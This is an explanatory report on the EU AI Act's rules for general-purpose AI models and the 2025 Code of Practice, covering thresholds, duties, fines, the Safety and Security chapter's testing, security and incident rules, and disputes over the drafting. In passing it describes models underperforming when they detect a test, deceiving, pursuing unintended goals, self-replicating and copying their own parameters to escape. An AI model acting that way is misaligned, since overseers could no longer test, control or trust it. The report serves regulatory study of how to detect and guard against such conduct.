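# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the Pressure to Simplify and Delay the AI Act

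## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and the role of the code

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sorts these systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with minimal or no risk. Chapter V separately governs the models inside such products. The first draft had no rules for these models, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*; lawmakers added the rules as generative AI spread.

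On 10 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, received the final text of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how developers can meet their duties under Chapter V of the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Meanwhile, companies, member states and the US government were pressing the EU to pause or simplify its AI rules, and US federal policy was moving away from such rules. Whether the EU's rules last matters a good deal to people who want binding safety rules on the most capable models.

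### Which models the rules cover

Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes an AI system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Article 3(63) defines a model as general-purpose if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream products. Developers can't easily tell whether a model meets these criteria, so the European Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb. A model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A narrow model above this threshold may still fall outside the definition, and a versatile one below it may fall inside.

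The stricter duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. Its *Article 51* page gives the official wording of the two ways a model can enter this group. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for general-purpose models. The second is a Commission decision, made on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact even though it used less computation. In deciding, the Commission may consider how autonomously the model acts and which tools it can use.

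The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not reopen the law. This lets it update the figure as training becomes more efficient. A future Commission could also raise the threshold and release some models from the presumption, unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, objected within three months.

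A provider, the company that develops a model and markets it under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may contest the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission explains that safeguards generally do not count as evidence, because it assesses the risk the model presents without them. The provider must meet its duties while the Commission considers the case. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it changes the model significantly. The guidelines' indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

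Most of these duties apply upon "placing on the market", the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. Downloads of an openly released model can count, as can internal use if a service to outside customers in the EU depends on the model or if the use affects the rights of people there. Recital 97 of the Act makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that this exception does not extend to models with systemic risk. However, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. It is not obvious from the text how the rules apply to a very capable model that its developer runs only in-house.

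### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under Article 53, whose official wording stands on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

- It must keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, for the authorities to see on request.
- It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
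- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the opt-outs of rightsholders.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content on which it trained the model.

Providers of free and open-source models escape the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four more for models with systemic risk:

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
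- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, marketing or use.
- It must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.
- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not specify which capabilities to test for, how much risk is too much, or who should do the testing. The European Commission interprets the reporting duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters and incidents in which a model copies its own parameters to an outside system. Most of the detail, however, was left to the code, particularly its Safety and Security chapter.

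### What a code of practice is in law

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The office may invite providers and national authorities to help draft them, and civil society, academia and other companies may support the work. The drafters missed the 2 May 2025 deadline by about ten weeks. If they had failed altogether, the Commission could have written common rules itself and made them binding through an implementing act, another form of secondary legislation. The current text of *Article 56* keeps that fallback for when the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

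The Commission decides whether to approve a code. It must assess whether the code covers the duties, take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and publish the result. Both bodies have confirmed that the 2025 code is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Of the code's three chapters, Transparency and Copyright are for all providers, and Safety and Security is for the few whose models have systemic risk. A provider can sign a single chapter, as the American developer xAI did.

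Signing the code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes offer. It also undertook that, after August 2025, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A provider that does not sign has the same duties, but it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and argue to the Commission that they are adequate. Signing is therefore voluntary in a fairly limited sense, because it changes only how a company proves its compliance.

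Signing the code commits a provider to follow it but does not prove that the provider complies with the law. The Commission can still examine whether a signatory keeps its commitment and meets the underlying duties. EU product law has a stronger instrument called a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one receives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities start by assuming it meets the duties the standard covers. Article 53 reserves this presumption for standards. Providers may only "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, and only until a harmonised standard is published. Breaching the code is therefore not in itself a breach of the law, although it would leave the signatory without its chosen means of proof.

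The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes codes of practice in a recital as having "limited legal effect" and gives this as a reason to withdraw the Commission's power to approve them by implementing act. Signatories lost nothing through the amendment, since they can still rely on any code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. But the Commission can no longer use an implementing act to give the code a more formal legal standing.

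### The timetable

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 apply to models new to the EU market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce these duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply, and enforcement extends to them |

For one year, providers of new models had legal duties that nobody could enforce with a fine. The European Commission planned to hold technical exchanges with providers during that year and expected providers of systemic-risk models to report to it without being asked. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

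The transitional period in the last row of the table may also cover model versions released after 2 August 2025. The Commission treats every version that a provider derives from one large pre-training run (the long first phase of training, which uses most of the data) as the same model, whatever name the company sells it under. If the first version reached the EU market before that date, a later and more capable one may therefore have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission concedes that this period may still apply to a release "happening now". It adds that determining whether a release is a new model may require technical details that companies do not publish, so outsiders cannot reliably count how many current products benefit.

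### Powers and fines

Supervision of general-purpose models belongs to the Commission alone, with no share for national regulators, and the AI Office does the work. Its powers form a ladder:

1. Under Article 91 it can send a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers with a deadline.
2. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself.
3. Article 93 lets it require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU or have the provider withdraw or recall it.
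4. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that has broken the rules intentionally or negligently.

A provider can be fined without the other steps being taken first. It can also be fined for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. According to the same note, a business that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has infringed the Act, and a well-supported complaint can give the office grounds to start an inquiry.

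In the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion the sum is

0.03 × €20,000,000,000 = €600,000,000.

The ceiling is €600 million because that exceeds €15 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is €15 million; above that, it equals about eleven days of the company's revenue. The Commission sets the actual fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code. A rich developer could probably absorb a fine of eleven days' revenue, but losing the right to offer its best model in the EU might well hurt it more. Article 93 is therefore arguably the stronger threat, though also the politically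 hardest for a regulator to carry out.

### Five tests of a durable venue

A jurisdiction can pass an ambitious law on frontier safety (preventing large-scale harm from the most capable models) and still prove a poor place to have focused one's effort. A jurisdiction is a durable venue for that effort if it passes five tests.

1. The duties stay in law. For the EU this means that Articles 51 to 55 survive amendment in substance, and that no one empties them by other means, such as a much higher compute threshold.
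2. The dates hold. A duty that lawmakers postpone each time it is about to bite has little effect on anyone, even if its wording never changes.
3. The rules bind the leading developers. On paper the Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. In practice a developer could keep a model out of Europe, or refuse the code and offer something vaguer in its place, so the test looks at the particular companies at the frontier.
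4. The regulator uses its powers. A request for information is a start, but it is the lowest rung, and the test is only fully met if the AI Office goes on to evaluate models and impose measures where it finds cause.
5. Practice changes. Developers test, secure, report on or delay their models in ways they otherwise would not have.

The tests can have different results. Lawmakers could leave every article intact while the AI Office never opens a case, or a company could change its conduct because it expects enforcement that never comes. The fifth test matters most to anyone who cares about the risk itself, but it is the hardest to judge, because a developer that publishes a safety evaluation after August 2025 might have published it anyway.

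## What the Safety and Security chapter requires

The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, each divided into more detailed measures, and four appendices that contain most of the technical rules. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) ties the opening commitments to Article 55(1) of the AI Act. The chairs and vice-chairs say they assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have duties under that article, in a statement that accompanies *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

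The commitments require a signatory to set out how it manages systemic risk in general. For each model, it must then identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also report the outcome to the AI Office and keep monitoring the model after release.

### The Safety and Security Framework

Commitment 1 requires each signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework that covers the company's overall approach rather than a single model. The company must explain how it decides that a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need as its models become more dangerous, and who is responsible for what. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders can influence its decision to go ahead with a model. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published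 a free template for the framework with example wording and blanks to fill in, but warned that it may not fully satisfy the code.

In the Framework, the company names "trigger points" at which it will run quick, often automated tests while the model is still in development, for instance each time training has used a certain amount of computation or the model gains access to a new tool. The company also estimates when it will first have a model more dangerous than any it has built. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company has to state its assumptions. If companies make these estimates honestly, the AI Office gets some warning of more dangerous models.

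A signatory must review the Framework at least every 12 months after it places a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works. The review covers whether the signatory has followed the Framework, including each departure and the reason for it. When the signatory changes the Framework, it adds a changelog that explains how and why.

### Four specified risks and the search for others

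Commitment 2 concerns the identification of risks. Every signatory must assess four of them, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The model could help someone cause an attack or accident with such materials, for example by making a weapon much easier to build or much more destructive.
- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include goals that differ from what its developers intended, deception, self-replication and a model that improves AI systems on its own.
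- Cyber offence. The model could enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, by finding weaknesses in software or writing the code that exploits them.
- Harmful manipulation. Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual.

The signatory must then look for further risks, starting from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power, and risks to animal welfare. The signatory lists possible risks, considers what might cause each one, and checks whether each is systemic under the law. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced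 models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

A company can follow this process in good faith and find no risks to add to the four specified ones. That would be a problem for fundamental rights in particular. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four as something providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In the code, they are only one of the five types of risk that a company searches for possible additions.

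For each risk it has identified, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm might come about. It decides how many to write and how detailed to make them.

### Testing the model

Commitment 3 divides risk analysis into five parts. The signatory gathers general information, such as research literature and records of past incidents. It tests the model. It works out the steps by which the model could cause harm. It estimates how probable and severe that harm would be, using either a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". It also monitors the model after release.

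The rules on testing, in Appendix 3, are more demanding. A model can appear safe because the testers did not try hard enough, or because it performs worse when it detects a test. The signatory must therefore use techniques that draw out the model's full abilities, such as better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training. It must at least match the skill of people who might misuse the model, and test the model in the kind of set-up customers will use. The European Commission cites this last rule among several that cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), but it calls its views on agents preliminary.

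Testers also need enough time, staff and computing power, and access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

A company's own tests are not enough. For each risk, qualified external evaluators must test the model as well, and they must have no financial or managerial dependence on the company. Two exceptions apply:

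1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and the new model must score no higher on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from trivial increases.
2. The company looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

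The first exception is of little use for a model that advances the frontier, because such a model will usually score higher than its predecessors. It helps more with smaller or cheaper models. Its weakness is that a model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as the reference even if it never went through the code's assessment, provided the company knows the model well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The second exception depends more on good faith, since the company judges who is qualified. The company must justify its use of either exception to the AI Office.

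After releasing a model, a signatory must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, a version with minimal safeguards, and any available written reasoning from either version. The similarly-safe exception applies here too. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

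### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, the company sets its own "systemic risk tiers" in its Framework. These are levels of danger defined mainly by what a model can do. For cyber offence, a company might put a model in tier 1 if it can explain known attacks, tier 2 if it can break into a poorly defended network unaided, and tier 3 if it can do the same to a well-defended one. The company then states which safeguards each tier requires. Tiers must be measurable, so this scheme would satisfy the code only if the company defined phrases like "poorly defended" in a testable way.

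At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so the company has to describe a more dangerous stage before its model reaches it. For risks other than the four specified ones, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The signatory must apply these criteria with a safety margin to allow for abilities the tests missed, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that someone might get around. It must also justify why its approach keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The code contains no figure for either, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths.

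The company may not proceed until the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must, depending on the case, hold the model back, restrict access or withdraw the model from the market, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. As worded, the rule covers further development and use of a model as well as its release.

AIGI (2025), an AI governance research group at the University of Oxford, gives two reasons for using tiers: they force people to decide how much risk they will accept, and they set the points at which stronger precautions begin. A company that has written down in advance what would make a model too dangerous also finds it harder to dismiss that result later, when the launch date is near and competitors are ahead. It can still rewrite the tier, but the AI Office will see the change in the changelog.

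### Safety and security measures

Commitment 5 lets signatories choose their safety measures, but the measures must be "appropriate" and sufficiently robust against attempts to defeat them with clever prompts or further training. The chapter lists options, none of them compulsory in itself, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages.

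The security rules in Commitment 6 are more definite. Their main purpose is to prevent theft of the model and unauthorised access to it. A signatory sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outside groups unconnected to any state. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with good attack tools but no prior access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, including disgruntled employees and the AI model itself, which might try to copy its own parameters out.

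The compulsory list does not include state intelligence services, which could easily exceed that budget. They are covered only if the company decides they are among the "other expected threat actors". A developer of one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that no state is interested in the model, but the code leaves open whether the developer must include states.

The measures listed in Appendix 4 include a register of every device that holds the model's parameters, strong encryption, a check at least every six months on who and what has access, background checks on staff, and isolated environments to keep models from escaping. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains the change to the AI Office. A model is exempt from these rules if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download, and they stop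 applying to a model when the company publishes its parameters.

### The Model Report

The results of all this go into the Safety and Security Model Report under Commitment 7. The central part is the company's argument that the risks are acceptable, together with the conditions under which the argument would fail. The rest supplies the evidence:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how it is meant to behave
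- the results of every relevant test, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each
- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards
- the safeguards and their known limits
- available reports from external evaluators, or the reason there were none
- a general account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The random examples are useful because an official can learn little from a test score alone about whether the model lacked the ability or refused to answer. Five transcripts may be enough to see the difference, and the AI Office can ask for more.

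The company must also tell the office about discoveries that could change the risks from AI models more widely, such as a new way to improve models or a sign that people can no longer follow a model's written reasoning. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in their reports.

### How a vague duty gets its meaning

Under Commitment 8, Measure 8.1 requires signatories to "clearly define" four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Signatories must allocate these across the levels of the company in a way that suits its structure. The commitment's other two measures require appropriate resources and a "healthy risk culture".

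A company counts as fulfilling Measure 8.1 if a board committee provides oversight, the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risk, a separate executive such as a chief risk officer monitors it, and an internal audit function provides assurance. Other arrangements are allowed, but it is unclear how far they can differ from this one.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addresses this question. Published on 28 October, more than fifteen months after the code, it focuses on Measure 8.1, where clarification is most needed. It uses the usual methods of legal interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also weighs two principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has a practical effect).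 It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for each measure and a checklist for Measure 8.1.

These methods give different answers when a large company's head of research also monitors the risks of that research. On a literal reading, the company has clearly defined the responsibility, since everyone knows who holds it. The surrounding text counts against the arrangement, because the set pattern keeps monitoring separate from research and product work. The purpose also counts against it, because someone whose success depends on finishing a model is badly placed to warn against that model. Proportionality might allow a small company more leeway, and the pattern for small companies requires only that one executive have the task.

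The checklist's items are recommendations, so a company can ignore one without breaking the law. Signatories have agreed to read the chapter together with AI Office guidance, but it is unclear whether a Commission report like this one counts as such guidance. In practice, a company that departs from the checklist will probably be asked why.

Risk culture is hard to assess with any comparable method. The chapter gives examples of a healthy culture, such as staff feeling able to raise concerns and no retaliation against those who inform the authorities, but these are indicators rather than separate duties. The chairs and vice-chairs saw a gap in legal protection for whistleblowers, and their statement in the Future of Life Institute edition recommended that the AI Office open its own whistleblowing channel.

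### Incidents and records

Commitment 9 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents in which a signatory's model was involved, directly or indirectly. They depend on the harm:

| Result of the incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
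| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines seem to depend more on how fast the damage could spread than on how grave it is, since companies have five more days to report a death than a data breach. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. The company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm, and it may report late only in exceptional circumstances.

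The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, what the company is doing about it and what it thinks the authorities should do. A root cause analysis can follow. The company must report again at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A near miss can oblige the company to revise its Model Report, but does not require its own incident report.

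Under Commitment 10, signatories keep detailed technical records for at least ten years after release and show them to the AI Office on request. They must keep incident records for at least five years. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material.

### One model from training to an incident

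Suppose a company is training its first model with systemic risk. On 1 March 2027 it realises that the training run will pass 10^25 operations. It releases the model in the EU on 1 September. On 10 November it learns that criminals used the model to break into a logistics firm and steal customer records. The latest dates for its documents would be as follows:

| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notification to the Commission that the model will cross the threshold |
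| 12 April 2027 | Framework, with the company's internal approval |
| 19 April 2027 | Unredacted copy of the Framework to the AI Office, if approval came on 12 April |
| 1 September 2027 | Model Report to the AI Office |
| 15 November 2027 | Initial incident report |
| 13 December 2027 | Intermediate incident report |
| 18 February 2028 | Final incident report, if the company resolves the incident on 20 December |
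| 1 March 2028 | Updated Model Report, if the model is still among the company's most capable and no update has gone out since release |
| 1 September 2028 | Review of the Framework |

Between April and September the company runs its quick tests at the trigger points, finds external evaluators, gives them roughly the four weeks from 5 to 30 July, and completes the full assessment. It reports the results to the AI Office only in the Model Report, which isn't due until the model goes on the market.

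The company doesn't have to wait for an answer, because the code lets the AI Office examine the report but gives it no power to approve a model before release. The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, in this case on 22 September, if the office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Customers could then use the model for three weeks before any official sees the complete test results.

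After the break-in, the company must also check whether its original argument still holds. If it had told the AI Office that its filters would stop this sort of attack, it has to update the Model Report, because the filters evidently failed. The code sets no fixed deadline for the update, only a "reasonable amount of time", but the company must get the new version to the office within five business days of approving it internally. If the company decides to change the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the changed version.

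### Fixed duties and matters of judgement

An outsider with access to the documents could check much of this without technical knowledge. They could see whether the company submitted its Framework and incident reports on time, assessed all four risks, defined a tier that the model has not reached, provided five examples per test, kept its records, and involved an external evaluator. Many of the security measures are nearly as easy to verify, although a company may substitute measures of its own.

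The company decides the rest: where the tiers lie, how large a safety margin to leave, which safeguards are robust enough, how many outside evaluators are adequate, and whether the risk is acceptable. These decisions determine whether a dangerous model reaches the public. The glossary slightly limits the company's discretion over some of these decisions. For example, it defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond what providers generally accept as best practice, so a company can't defend a weak test by saying that its competitors use it too.

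The best argument for leaving so much open is that fixed technical rules go out of date quickly. The chairs and vice-chairs give the example of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. It covered a handful of models when the law passed, but they cite estimates that hundreds will exceed it within a few years. If the code had named particular tests in July 2025, those could also have become outdated, and companies would have gone on passing them long after they stopped revealing anything. A duty to use state-of-the-art methods gets stricter as the methods improve, without anyone having to amend the text. It also lets companies adopt better safeguards that the drafters had not thought of.

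Critics reply that the AI Office cannot easily compare what it receives. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that companies have "considerable discretion" over how they test for biological risks and report the results, so their methods, baselines and formats differ. Companies also focus their tests on ordinary public access and less consistently cover special programmes that give selected users a more capable or less restricted model. If one company reports a "moderate" biological risk and another a "low" one, the difference may come from the models or only from the tests.

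Martino Lena (2026) makes a related complaint in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Someone at each company decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but providers do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices that would make them visible without dictating them. This modest remedy would keep most of the flexibility. The Model Report must already include a detailed justification for release, so the AI Office may have part of what she wants, but in a form that varies from company to company and that the public cannot see.

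The AI Office can also narrow the discretion over time by interpreting the code, without changing it. Under a "marginal risk" clause, for example, a company judges its model against the danger that other available models already pose, which could let every developer excuse itself by pointing to the others. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office accepted these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements of evidence and procedure, according to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. The office also said that data on how people actually use a model can form part of the monitoring after release.

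This approach relies on officials who can tell a sound safety argument from one that only seems plausible. They can easily prove that a report was late, but to reject a company's safety margin they have to argue with the people who built the model and know it far better than they do. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit, along with better pay and faster recruitment.

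The case for flexibility is much stronger for testing methods than for the limit on acceptable risk. Methods change from year to year, and developers often know them best. But how much danger the public should bear is not a technical question, and there is no obvious reason to let the company that profits from the model decide it. Although Article 55 sets no limit, the drafters could have proposed a minimum standard, such as a ban on releasing any model that provides a specified level of help with biological weapons, and left companies free to choose how to test for it.

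## How the code was drafted and who had influence

The experts who drafted the code had about nine months to write it, because the AI Act required it to be ready by 2 May 2025. On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the AI Office invited model providers, other businesses, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics to apply by 25 August to take part. The European Commission (2024) planned three rounds of drafting and a closing meeting in April 2025.

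### Working groups and chairs

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September 2024. The AI Office set up four working groups and let participants choose one or more. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should manage it internally.

Participants discussed each draft in their working groups and sent written comments, and then the chairs and vice-chairs revised the text. They also met the AI Board and members of the European Parliament. Model providers attended separate workshops with the chairs in every round because they were the code's "main addressees", according to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first of these workshops took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft.

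Of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs, nine worked on systemic risk. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the official biographies:

- Risk assessment: Matthias Samwald (chair) was a professor at the Medical University of Vienna who worked on AI in science and medicine. Marta Ziosi researched standards for frontier AI at AIGI in Oxford. Alexander Zacherl had worked at DeepMind and helped build the technical team of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.
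- Technical measures: Yoshua Bengio (chair) had won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Daniel Privitera ran the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin, and was lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety. Nitarshan Rajkumar had co-founded the UK institute as a government adviser.
- Internal governance: Marietje Schaake (chair) was a fellow at Stanford and had been a member of the European Parliament for ten years. Markus Anderljung researched AI regulation and had been deputy director of GovAI. Anka Reuel was a doctoral candidate at Stanford who worked on technical AI governance.

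The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for a balance of gender and nationality. Several had already worked on the dangers of the most advanced models. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, called the process "highly expert-driven" in *The EU Code of Practice* and considered this a key to its success, because so few people understand the subject. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the selection and the chairs' international expertise. The pool of specialists is small enough that some organisations now studying the code, such as AIGI and GovAI, have ties to the people who wrote it.

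### From 22 measures to 12 commitments

| Version | For all providers | For systemic risk | Performance indicators | Written comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | 5 measures | 17 measures | Planned | 354, due 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | 2 commitments | 19 commitments | Provisional examples | 336, due 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | 2 commitments | 16 commitments | None | Due 30 March |
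| 10 July 2025 | 2 commitments | 10 commitments | None | No further round |

The first version was 36 pages long, fairly general, and included open questions for readers. In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the chairs and vice-chairs explained that they wanted broad agreement on the structure first and had not had time for detailed proposals. They also planned to write the details last so they would reflect the latest developments.

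The drafters then had three weeks to read 354 submissions and produce the second draft, which was nearly twice as long as the first. They warned in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not yet worked on it.

This version contained the first examples of key performance indicators, which show whether a company is carrying out a measure. For a filter against dangerous requests, an indicator might be the share of test attacks it blocks. The drafters considered requiring companies to adopt certain safeguards if a model had a certain dangerous capability, and using indicators to track those safeguards. Several indicators for one severe risk could have forced a company either to act or to demonstrate that the harm was extremely unlikely.

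The March version had no indicators, and its drafting principles no longer included the example of tying safeguards to capabilities. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), the chairs and vice-chairs told readers not to expect indicators in the final code and said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They said their general aims were a more streamlined structure, clarification, essential detail and simplification.

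An indicator lets an official compare a result with a figure agreed beforehand, whereas a report gives the official the company's own account of what it did and why it considers that enough. The change from indicators to reports probably explains a good part of why the final chapter sets firm requirements for documents and deadlines but leaves so much else to the company's judgement. It is hard to know how much was lost, because the examples were provisional, some were not quantitative, and a badly chosen number can be easy to satisfy without making a model any safer.

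Much of the fall from 18 commitments to 12 came from merging, so it matters less than it may seem. For example, the December version had separate commitments on analysing risks and collecting evidence, and Commitment 3 of the final text covers both. Other subjects no longer have their own commitment, such as whistleblower protection, which is now part of a measure on risk culture.

The Commission had announced the third version for the week of 17 February, but it appeared about three weeks later, in March. The final text was also late, so companies had just over three weeks between its publication and the start of their duties on 2 August. The March version was the last on which all participants could comment, so the drafters made their final changes without another open round.

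### The dispute over industry's access

In spring 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation of the drafting process. They interviewed insiders, some of whom asked to remain anonymous, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft sent to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* concludes that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and used them to weaken the code.

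The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations, but about 350 of them could not attend the provider workshops. The reported list of invitees included 15 US companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. These 15 made up nearly half the list, which implies a little over 30 invitations. The Commission had promised to give all participants the minutes, but the groups' sources said it did not.

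Ordinary participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. These participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen to find possible allies. Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, recalled the organisers saying that only minor changes were still possible.

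The investigation also covered the consultants the Commission had hired to support the AI Office. Wavestone had worked with Microsoft and Google Cloud; Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model providers; and the Centre for European Policy Studies had the large technology companies among its paying members. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings, handled communications and reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and are "not illegal", but may be politically problematic.

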